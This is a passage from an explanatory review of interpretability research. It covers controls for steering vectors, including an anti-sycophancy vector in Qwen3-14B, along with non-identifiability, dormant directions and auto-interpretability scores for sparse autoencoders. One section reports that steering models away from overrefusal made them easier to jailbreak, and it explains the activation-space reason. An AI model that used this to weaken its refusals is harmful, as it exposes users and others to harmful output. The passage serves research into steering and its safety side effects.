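Two of the nine predictions were that a steering vector would change behaviour much more than a random direction, and much more than a vector built from the same prompts with shuffled labels. In August 2026, Luo and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-14B. They built a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, using the standard method of averaging over contrast pairs. They then measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers on 128 test items.

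### Why equal length is not an equal dose

Researchers usually give a random direction the same length as the steering vector. That equalises the change to the activation but not the change to the output, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of a random direction lies in directions that later layers hardly respond to, so it may have a weaker effect than the steering vector only because most of it does nothing. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) raises the related concern that a direction drawn uniformly from the whole space is unlike the changes that normally occur inside a model.

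Luo and colleagues therefore matched the change in output. If p is the model's probability for each next token without steering and q is the probability with steering, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing and 0.1 if it turns an even choice between two tokens into 71 to 29. For each vector v, Luo and colleagues searched for the strength c that brought the average divergence on neutral prompts to between 0.09 and 0.11. They chose c without looking at the behaviour score, so they couldn't tune c to favour any vector.

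For small changes,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

change in behaviour ≈ c v·∇s = √(2 KL) × v·∇s / √(vᵀFv)

Here ∇s is the gradient of the behaviour score, and F, the Fisher information, is a matrix that measures how strongly small movements in each direction change the output probabilities. Suppose the activation has two entries, F has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ∇s is (3, 0.2). At length one, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) change the score by 3 and 0.2, so the first looks 15 times as effective. To produce a divergence of 0.1, the first vector needs a strength of 0.45 and the second needs 4.5. At those strengths they change the score by 1.34 and 0.89, so the first is only 1.5 times as effective.

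Steering strength also matters when researchers compare models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the same raw strength was used for every model. But the added vector's length ranged from 12 to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. When they set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend with model size, although the data were still consistent with a moderate one.

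### Three families of comparison vectors

Luo and colleagues compared the steering vector with 320 vectors from each of three families, or 960 in all:

- Random directions point anywhere in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.
- Subspace directions are random too, but lie within the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most.
- Sign-flipped vectors come from the same contrast pairs as the steering vector. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to reverse the difference between the two activations before averaging.

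The steering vector raised the score by 4.23, measured as a difference in logits. The comparison vectors had the same KL dose:

| Family | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors that beat the steering vector | Adjusted p-value | Typical size of cosine with the steering vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
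| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .01558 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The first prediction therefore holds in this case. But random directions also had an average effect of 1.12, which is 26.5% of the steering vector's. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so the average would be zero if the effect depended only on the gradient. The nonzero average must come from curvature, which makes most disturbances of this size push the score the same way. That could happen if the unsteered model is already very likely to agree with the user, because almost any disruption would then make agreement less likely.

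In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering the language model OLMo in a random direction also changed the events in the stories it wrote. At the two highest strengths, the share of "social" events fell by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Steering towards the social category still gave shares 24 to 34 points higher than the random direction did, and steering away from it gave shares 18 to 25 points lower. The experiment used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies from one random direction to another.

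### How close does a vector have to be?

Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 vectors by their cosine similarity with the steering vector:

| Average cosine | Effect, as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the steering vector) | 100% |

The direction matters, because the effect rises steadily with a vector's cosine similarity to the steering vector and reverses for opposing vectors. Adding the exact opposite of the steering vector lowered the score by 3.90. But a vector at a cosine of 0.30, more than 70 degrees away, has almost three quarters of the steering vector's effect. Outperforming random directions shows that the steering vector works better than vectors at right angles to it, but doesn't show that it is the only effective direction.

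The groups mix the three families, which differ in more than their cosine. None of the random directions had a cosine near 0.30, so the vectors in that group come from the other two families and may share other directions that affect the behaviour. Luo and colleagues also hadn't planned to calculate the cosines, and did so only after the experiment. The profile covers one behaviour, one layer and one model, and they say the most important question they leave open is whether it generalises.

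A second experiment showed the same flattening. Luo and colleagues built vectors with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score and applied them at the same KL dose. Raising this cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, increased the effect only 2.5 times, from 1.70 to 4.27. The original steering vector has a cosine of only 0.154 with the gradient, about eleven times the typical chance value, but at this dose that was enough for almost the full effect.

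### How four vectors decided the result

Luo and colleagues calculated the p-value for each family as Méloux and colleagues did for random networks. They counted the vectors that matched or beat the steering vector, then added one to that count and to the total. With 320 vectors and none that matched or beat the steering vector, p is 1/321, or .0031. Luo and colleagues then applied Holm's correction for the three families, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it. The random family gets 3/321 = .00935. The subspace family would get 2/321, so it is raised to .00935 as well. Four sign-flipped vectors did better than the steering vector, so that family gets 5/321 = .01558.

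Luo and colleagues set the threshold at .01 in advance, so the steering vector passed against the first two families and failed against the third. The failure was narrow, since with two better vectors instead of four, the third value would have been 3/321, which is below the threshold.

The number of vectors limits how small a p-value such a test can produce. Luo and colleagues first drew 100 vectors per family, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or 3/101 (.0297) after multiplication by 3. No steering vector could have passed, because passing required a value below .01. Getting below .01 takes at least 300 vectors per family, since 3/301 is just under .01.

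Luo and colleagues' full test also checked for items on which steering backfires. It compared the seventh-smallest of the 128 item effects with the same value for the other vectors. The steering vector's value was −1.5, so at least seven items moved substantially the wrong way, and the vector failed the check against all three families. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often a good vector would fail this check, so they conclude that the result does not establish the claim, but they do not treat it as evidence against the claim.

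### Why sign-flipped vectors resemble the original

After random sign flips, a quarter of the vectors still had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original steering vector, so the flips did not reliably destroy it.

Suppose four contrast pairs have the differences (3, 4), (3, −4), (3, 4) and (3, −4). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0). If the coin tosses reverse only the second pair, the average becomes (1.5, 2). Its length is 2.5 instead of 3, and its cosine with the original vector is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Matching the dose removes the difference in length but not the difference in direction.

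More pairs don't solve the problem. With n pairs, random signs shrink the part that all pairs share to about 1/√n of its size in a single pair, but they shrink everything else by the same factor. The ratio stays the same, so the typical cosine is about

A = typical size of dᵢ·u / typical size of ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the steering vector scaled to length one, and "typical size" means the root mean square. In the example, A is 3/5 = 0.6. In Qwen3-14B it was 0.606, and the measured cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577. An even spread of cosines from −1 to 1 would have the same standard deviation, and would put 25% of them above 0.5. Across three sets of pairs and seven layers each, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, although all of these came from two related series of Qwen models.

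The four vectors that beat the steering vector had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93, so they pointed in much the same direction. Their success is not evidence that an unrelated vector can do the same job, but it doesn't invalidate the test. A randomisation test measures how often the procedure would give an effect this large if the labels within each pair meant nothing. Some coin tosses will restore most of the original labels by chance, and those cases belong in the comparison. The p-value of .0156 is still valid, but it doesn't distinguish the steering vector from vectors close to it.

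The p-value depends on exchangeability, the assumption that either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one if the labels meant nothing. That assumption is doubtful here because, in the pairs used to build the vector, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". A vector that made the model output "No" would therefore outperform most sign-flipped vectors, even if it had nothing to do with sycophancy.

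### Could any vector pass?

Luo and colleagues also ran positive controls, with 512 test items and 999 vectors per family. One control, which steered the model to continue English text in French, passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A second vector, meant as a harder comparison, steered against toxic language. It failed in Qwen but passed in DeepSeek.

These controls show that the full test can be passed, though the version they passed was slightly different. Its sign flips reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, which cancels much of what the pairs have in common. In the example with four pairs, reversing any two makes the first entry zero, so the flipped vector no longer resembles the original at all. The controls were therefore probably compared with flipped vectors that were easier to beat than those used for the anti-sycophancy vector. None of the three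 passes held up under a check that allowed slightly uneven odds in the sign flips, by a factor of up to 1.10.

The vectors with a known cosine to the gradient provide another positive control. In a version with 100 vectors per family, a vector needed a cosine of 0.20 to exceed the 95th percentile of all three families reliably, and 0.15 was not enough. A cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough to outperform all 320 random directions. A steering vector about as well aligned as the real one (0.154) can therefore easily outperform random directions and still fail the comparison with its own sign-flipped variants.

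### Correcting the user or opposing the user

None of these comparisons shows what the vector makes the model do. A vector that makes the model disagree with everyone will appear to reduce sycophancy if the user is wrong in every test question. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserts a wrong answer and a matching one in which the user asserts the correct answer. They scored the model's preference for the correct answer both by comparing whole answer choices and by comparing continuations of the text.

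In both models and on both measures, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four cases, it also lowered the score when the user was right, by 0.13 to 0.29. Those vectors seem to make the model disagree with the user rather than correct errors. Only Qwen's score for whole answers improved without a drop when the user was right, and even there the number of correct answers to wrong users went from 51 to 50 out of 64.

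Three people also rated the models' written answers without knowing which were steered. For DeepSeek, which had failed on scores, the share of correct answers when the user was wrong rose by 17 percentage points with steering, with no loss when the user was right. For Qwen, which had passed on scores, the share rose by less than 2 points. Nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit, so longer replies could look different.

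The vectors' effects also carried over poorly to new material. On 1,024 statements from a fact-checking dataset, Qwen's vector, rebuilt from the new material, shifted the scores as intended, but the vectors for DeepSeek and Gemma-3-27B did not. The choice of answers did not improve as expected in any of the three models.

### More models and behaviours

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied similar controls to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Raj fixed the layer and strength first, then compared each of 109 steering interventions with 20 random directions of equal length, 20 random directions with a matched KL divergence, and 20 sign-flipped vectors.

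On average, the steering vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, and each kind of control moved it by less than half a point. That supports both predictions much more broadly than the single case in Qwen3-14B. The steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of effects from equal-length directions in 96% of interventions, from KL-matched directions in 84%, and from sign-flipped vectors in 72.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure for sign-flipped vectors was only 53%. With 20 vectors, the 97.5th percentile depends on the one or two largest effects, so Raj treats these percentages as descriptive.

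Random directions had an average effect close to zero in Raj's study, but produced more than a quarter of the steering effect in the study by Luo and colleagues. One likely reason is that Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted movement in the intended direction as positive. If random directions always raise a score, the effect counts as positive in half of the interventions and negative in the other half, so it cancels out in the average. Raj's ratings of free text show some sign of this. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, steering towards and away from the behaviour had opposite effects, as it should.

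Random directions may also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors that make a model carry out a particular task with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the right task vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54, higher than a random direction (0.18) but lower than three other structured directions (0.61 to 0.67). If the random direction had been the only control, Qwen's vector would have seemed specific to its task.

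Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a similar gap between random and scrambled controls. The experiments gave models a multiple-choice question and claimed that an expert had chosen a certain wrong answer, then asked them to explain their own answers. In all three runs on one model, intervening on the direction that encoded the expert's answer changed the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the expert had named.

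### A specific direction for the wrong thing

A steering vector, like a probe, can beat every control and still encode something other than the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. In these questions, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed what the letters meant in the test questions but kept the same vectors.

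A vector that encodes the meaning "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that encodes the letter "C" should still favour C. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the vectors moved the scores 3.00 toward the old letters and 0.33 away from the right meanings. These figures are averages over several contrasts and four models, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length. Under all five new assignments, the vectors favoured the old letters more than the right meanings.

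The result depends on the task. On a dataset of good, acceptable and bad actions, the vectors reflected the meaning more than the letter. But Gao and colleagues show that comparing a vector with random directions can't rule out that it represents a letter instead of a concept, because a vector for the letter C is just as specific as a vector for a concept. The "No" and "Yes" in the sycophancy pairs could cause the same problem.

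### Side effects

A steering vector may also change much besides its target. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tests vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including persistence, tool use and deference to the user. All five mainly made the model more autonomous, and none had its largest effect on the trait it was meant to change. The vector for persistence raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by 0.52.

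Limiting the damage from steering on some benchmarks doesn't guarantee that it will be small on others. Raj chose steering strengths that were meant to lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on three standard benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among them, still fell by 10 points on average. With 64 questions per condition, the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

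Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should not change: general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs. Their main example is overrefusal, where a model rejects harmless requests such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones, including those with a jailbreak (text designed to get around the refusal). Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models, and every method used examples of harmful requests to help preserve refusal.

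| Model | Change in answers to harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests: before, change | Safety with jailbreaks: before, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.97, −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55, −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.88, −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60, −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | +0.16 to +0.32 | 0.95, −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92, −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2B | +0.09 to +0.18 | 0.92, +0.04 | 0.60, −0.16 to −0.10 |

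The models remained mostly safe on ordinary harmful requests, and in most cases their general abilities hardly changed. But every method made every model easier to jailbreak. Llama 8B lost more resistance to jailbreaks than it gained in helpfulness.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in the activations and found that a jailbreak moves a harmful request close to the harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above zero, and the score is 5 for a harmful request, 1 for the question about the prop knife and 1 for a harmful request with a jailbreak. Steering that subtracts 2 gets the model to answer the question about the knife, and the model still refuses the plain harmful request, which is now at 3. But the jailbroken request also falls to −1, so the model now complies with it.

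The problem also occurs outside refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a text supplied with a question over what they had learned in training. Without any text, Llama 8B answered about as well as it did before steering. When the text was on a related topic but irrelevant to the question, its accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

Goyal and Daumé compared steered models with unsteered ones, not with models steered in random directions. Any disturbance of the same size could therefore have caused some of the damage, although the overlap between jailbroken and harmless requests suggests that the chosen direction is at least partly responsible.

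## Is a steering vector unique, and does it work on every input?

Another of the nine predictions was that vectors pointing in very different directions would steer a behaviour equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such vectors exist whenever later layers don't respond to some directions. Their experiments are less convincing than the proof, but other work supports a weaker version of the prediction.

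### Adding a component that later layers ignore

For a small strength α, steering changes the output logits by about αJv. Here J, the Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every entry of the activation. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v + n has the same effect as v. The vectors with this property form the null space of J. Suppose the activation has two entries and the logits depend only on the first. Then v = (1, 0) and v + n = (1, 0) + (0, 5) = (1, 5) change the output equally, although their cosine similarity is only 1/√26, or 0.196.

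J differs between inputs, so n has to lie in the null space for all of them. A language model also has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its activation, so an exact null space may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on directions that have almost no effect. They estimate that these make up 86 to 94% of the activation space, based on recording activations for 200 prompts and counting the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. But 200 activations can vary in at most 200 directions, so about 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would show no variation regardless of how the model works. A lack of variation in a direction also doesn't show that a change in that direction would have almost no effect on later layers. They acknowledge that they did not verify this link.

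### Testing whether different vectors are equivalent

Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, which is about what chance would produce with 100 prompts per condition.

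However, the added vectors had a length of only one. If v has length 5, the sum of v and such a vector has a cosine of 0.98 with v, so a similar effect is unsurprising. In a separate test, the added vectors were as long as v. Adding them moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as steering had in Qwen and 54 to 84% as far in Llama, so the later layers clearly responded to these directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding n to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did. Geometry alone can explain this. Adding n moves v by a distance equal to its own length, while a random vector of that length is nearly perpendicular to v and so about √2 times as far away. If a model responded equally to every direction, the first change in the logits would therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71, of the second. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

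The most striking example compares two sentiment vectors for Llama. One was the usual mean difference, and the other was the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. Their cosine was −0.54, yet d was only 0.19. But d would also be small if neither vector had any effect, and the comparison includes no unsteered text to rule this out. Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, some of the ten pairs tested should have pushed in opposite directions. If the effects were strong, those pairs would have had a large d. No pair's d exceeded 0.27, which suggests that the effects were weak at this strength.

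Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, provide better evidence, because they compared the model with and without each vector. They built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven kinds of prompt for each. Some prompts contained the answer, and some began with an instruction or five examples. All seven kinds of vector raised the model's preference for the intended answer on average, and none was clearly the best. Yet vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because two vectors from the same kind of prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.99 when each was built from at least 200 examples.

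The prediction therefore holds for average effects in this model. Two vectors can also work through different directions that both affect the output, so the prediction doesn't require a null space.

This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that a vector's effect depends on its direction. Adding (0, 5) to (1, 0) keeps the component that has an effect, while replacing (1, 0) with (0, 5) removes it. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers match strengths. Scaled to length one, (1, 5) becomes (0.196, 0.981) and has about a fifth of the effect of (1, 0). But Luo and colleagues matched the change in output, which would require scaling this vector up until it regained its full effect. Components that have no effect may be one reason vectors at a cosine of 0.30 kept almost three quarters of the steering effect in their experiment.

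### How an edit can use a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call a direction dormant if activations hardly vary along it on real inputs, but a change along it would affect the output. They studied activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation on one input with the value from another input. If h and h′ are the two activations and v has length one, patching along v gives

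h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values and then back into x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first hidden value, h₁, doesn't affect the output, the second, h₂, is always zero on real inputs, and the third, h₃, carries the signal. Suppose x is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although h₃ hasn't changed. The output changed because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs was partly added to h₂.

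Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given the start of a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to the other person, the model predicts "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the intended effect. They searched both the residual stream and the hidden layer of an MLP, a small network inside each transformer layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

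| What they patched | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in this null space eliminated most of the effect, as expected if that part only supplied information to a dormant direction. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the MLP doesn't seem to carry this information in normal use. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction genuine.

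### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such effects as facts about how a network represents information. They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one prediction, so a component still matters if patching it removes nearly half of the preference.

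Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test, because the toy network's genuine direction fails it. They take (0, 0, 1), keep only the part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But patching requires a direction of length one, and this vector has a length of 0.45. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the toy network's output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), which is all that remains of either direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose output depends on up to 768 dimensions.

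Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, which involves no training. For small changes, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. If Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the output, the largest effect of any single direction is

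½(w·Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

In the toy network, w is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 4, but patching only the best single direction changes it by 8.3. DAS training usually rewards larger effects, so it favours such directions. Across six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where patching the whole activation had no clear positive effect. Patching a DAS direction had a clear positive effect at 4,300 of them.

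The comparison measures how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but doesn't identify the mechanism. In the toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole patch. In GPT-2, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole patch.

Ordinary steering vectors are probably less vulnerable to this problem because they are averages of differences between real activations. In the toy network, every such average is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), which has no dormant component. Excluding the name-choosing task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that untrained mean differences had 0.88 times the total effect of patching everything, so there was no overall excess. But Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching rather than steering, and researchers train some steering vectors to maximise their effect.

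### When steering pushes the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still have the wrong effect on some inputs, because the gradient of the behaviour score differs between inputs. Suppose the vector v is (1, 0), and the gradient is (2, 1) for one input and (−1, 1) for another. Per unit of strength, steering raises the first score by 2 and lowers the second by 1, for an average increase of 0.5.

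Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effects of steering on individual examples from 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the examples. The questions were multiple choice, and the intended answer was equally often A and B. Yet steering often worked better for one letter than the other, and the better letter varied between datasets. Some datasets with yes-or-no answers showed a similar bias towards one word. Balancing the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector works equally well for every form of the answer.

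The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models. Vectors usually still worked with new system and user prompts, though less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the new prompt. Tan and colleagues see this as a potential problem, because people will want to steer models towards behaviour the models don't normally show.

Braun and colleagues found that steering pushed about a third of examples the wrong way, with a range from 3 to 50% across datasets. Two measurements on the training activations predicted which datasets would be reliable. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each contrast pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Separability is the distance between the positive and negative averages along the steering vector, relative to the spread of each group:

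d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

The agreement is 0.6 for the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) in the earlier example, and 0.8 for (4, 3) and (4, −3). When agreement is higher, more sign-flipped vectors are also close to the original vector or its opposite, so the sign-flip control may be hardest to outperform for the behaviours that are easiest to steer.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same datasets and model, concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. Low agreement fits this explanation, but it could also arise if a dataset mixes several behaviours that each have their own direction, a possibility Tan and colleagues raise.

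*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor of the steering effect was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. The correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounted for about 58% of the variation. Vector length could explain part of this correlation, because a longer vector has a higher ratio and, unless rescaled, steers more strongly. But directional agreement doesn't depend on length, and its correlations were nearly as high, from 0.63 to 0.82 across the models.

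Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations with a known concept direction. The steering vector matched that direction more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). This supports the idea that steering fails when the examples don't reveal a clean direction, although the simulation assumes that such a direction exists. They stress that their evidence from real models is only correlational.

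These measurements predict how well a vector works across a whole dataset, but a user may need to know whether it will work on a particular prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) groups the prompts on which steering failed to produce the target token. In the most common group, which made up 30 to 90% of failures, the activation pointed away from the steering vector before steering began. The paper concludes that the model doesn't encode the concept for those prompts, but some of them may need stronger steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict steering success from a model's hidden states before the model finishes its answer.

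### Where the activations come from

The text and token position used to build a vector can also affect how well it works. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied these choices in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and kept the steering method fixed. They steered the models to mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse requests or give nonsensical answers. A steered answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the behaviour and was still readable. The average success rates were:

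| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

So text that already shows the behaviour was a poor source of activations on its own. Ye and colleagues suggest that the best activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. They tested this on tasks such as giving a word's antonym, where the model has finished the task once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer steered the models much better than activations averaged over text that included it.

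Ye and colleagues also removed, from the vectors built from prompts and answers, the component along a direction taken from just before the behaviour. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, with similar relative drops in the other models. This suggests that such vectors work partly because they contain that earlier signal. But they don't compare this drop with the drop from removing another direction that also steers well.

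The large differences between sources seem to contradict Braun and colleagues, who found that no kind of prompt was clearly better. One likely reason is that Braun and colleagues always subtracted negative examples from positive ones, which cancels much of what the prompts share. Some of the vectors Ye and colleagues tested used only positive examples. The studies also measured different outcomes, and raising the score of a given answer is easier than making a model write readable text that shows the behaviour.

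Ye and colleagues' remedy, tail subtraction, cancels shared content more precisely. They take the activation for a prompt that sets up the behaviour and subtract the activation for its final question and partial answer alone. With vectors built from averages, Gemma's success rate was 0.863 with tail subtraction, 0.601 when ordinary negative examples were subtracted, and 0.288 when nothing was. These are the best scores over many layers and strengths, so a user who must choose settings in advance might do worse. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, vectors from the last token of the prompt still did better than vectors averaged over the answer.

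## Do sparse autoencoders need a trained model, or a trained dictionary, to score well?

Two of the nine predictions were that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would score well even when they shouldn't. One was that SAEs trained on a random network would get auto-interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on the real network. The other was that an SAE with a fixed random dictionary would score nearly as well as one that learns its dictionary.

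In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised image classifiers, and then trained SAEs on it in the usual way. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Both groups found that some scores barely changed, but others fell clearly.

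### How a language model scores a latent

An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of it. There are three common versions of this test:

- Simulation: the model predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations.
- Detection: the model picks out the passages that contain a token on which the latent is active.
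- Fuzzing: some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones on which the latent is active.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing and checked it with detection. They report the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

All three versions measure how predictable a latent is. A latent that is active only on the word "small" is very easy to predict, but it shows only that the network can tell "small" from other words. The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text, the choice of examples, the wording of the descriptions and the model that writes them. These choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did.

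### Random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with its original starting weights, before any training
- a model with all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
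- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the word embeddings, so that a word has a different vector each time it occurs

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and the three random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained versions. The prediction about random networks therefore holds for large Pythia models, but Heap and colleagues scored only 100 latents per SAE and could have missed a small difference.

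The control scores low despite having trained weights, so the test doesn't give every SAE a high score. The models with random weights score high, and unlike the control, they give each word the same embedding every time. This suggests that the high scores come from the consistent embeddings.

The result was similar with ten times as much training data, and with dictionaries from 16 to 128 times as large as the activation. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also trained deliberately poor SAEs, with only twice as many latents as the activation has entries and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their auto-interpretability scores stayed about the same. Scores fell sharply in later layers when SAEs were trained on only a million tokens, so a low score can be a sign of far too little training.

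### Token entropy

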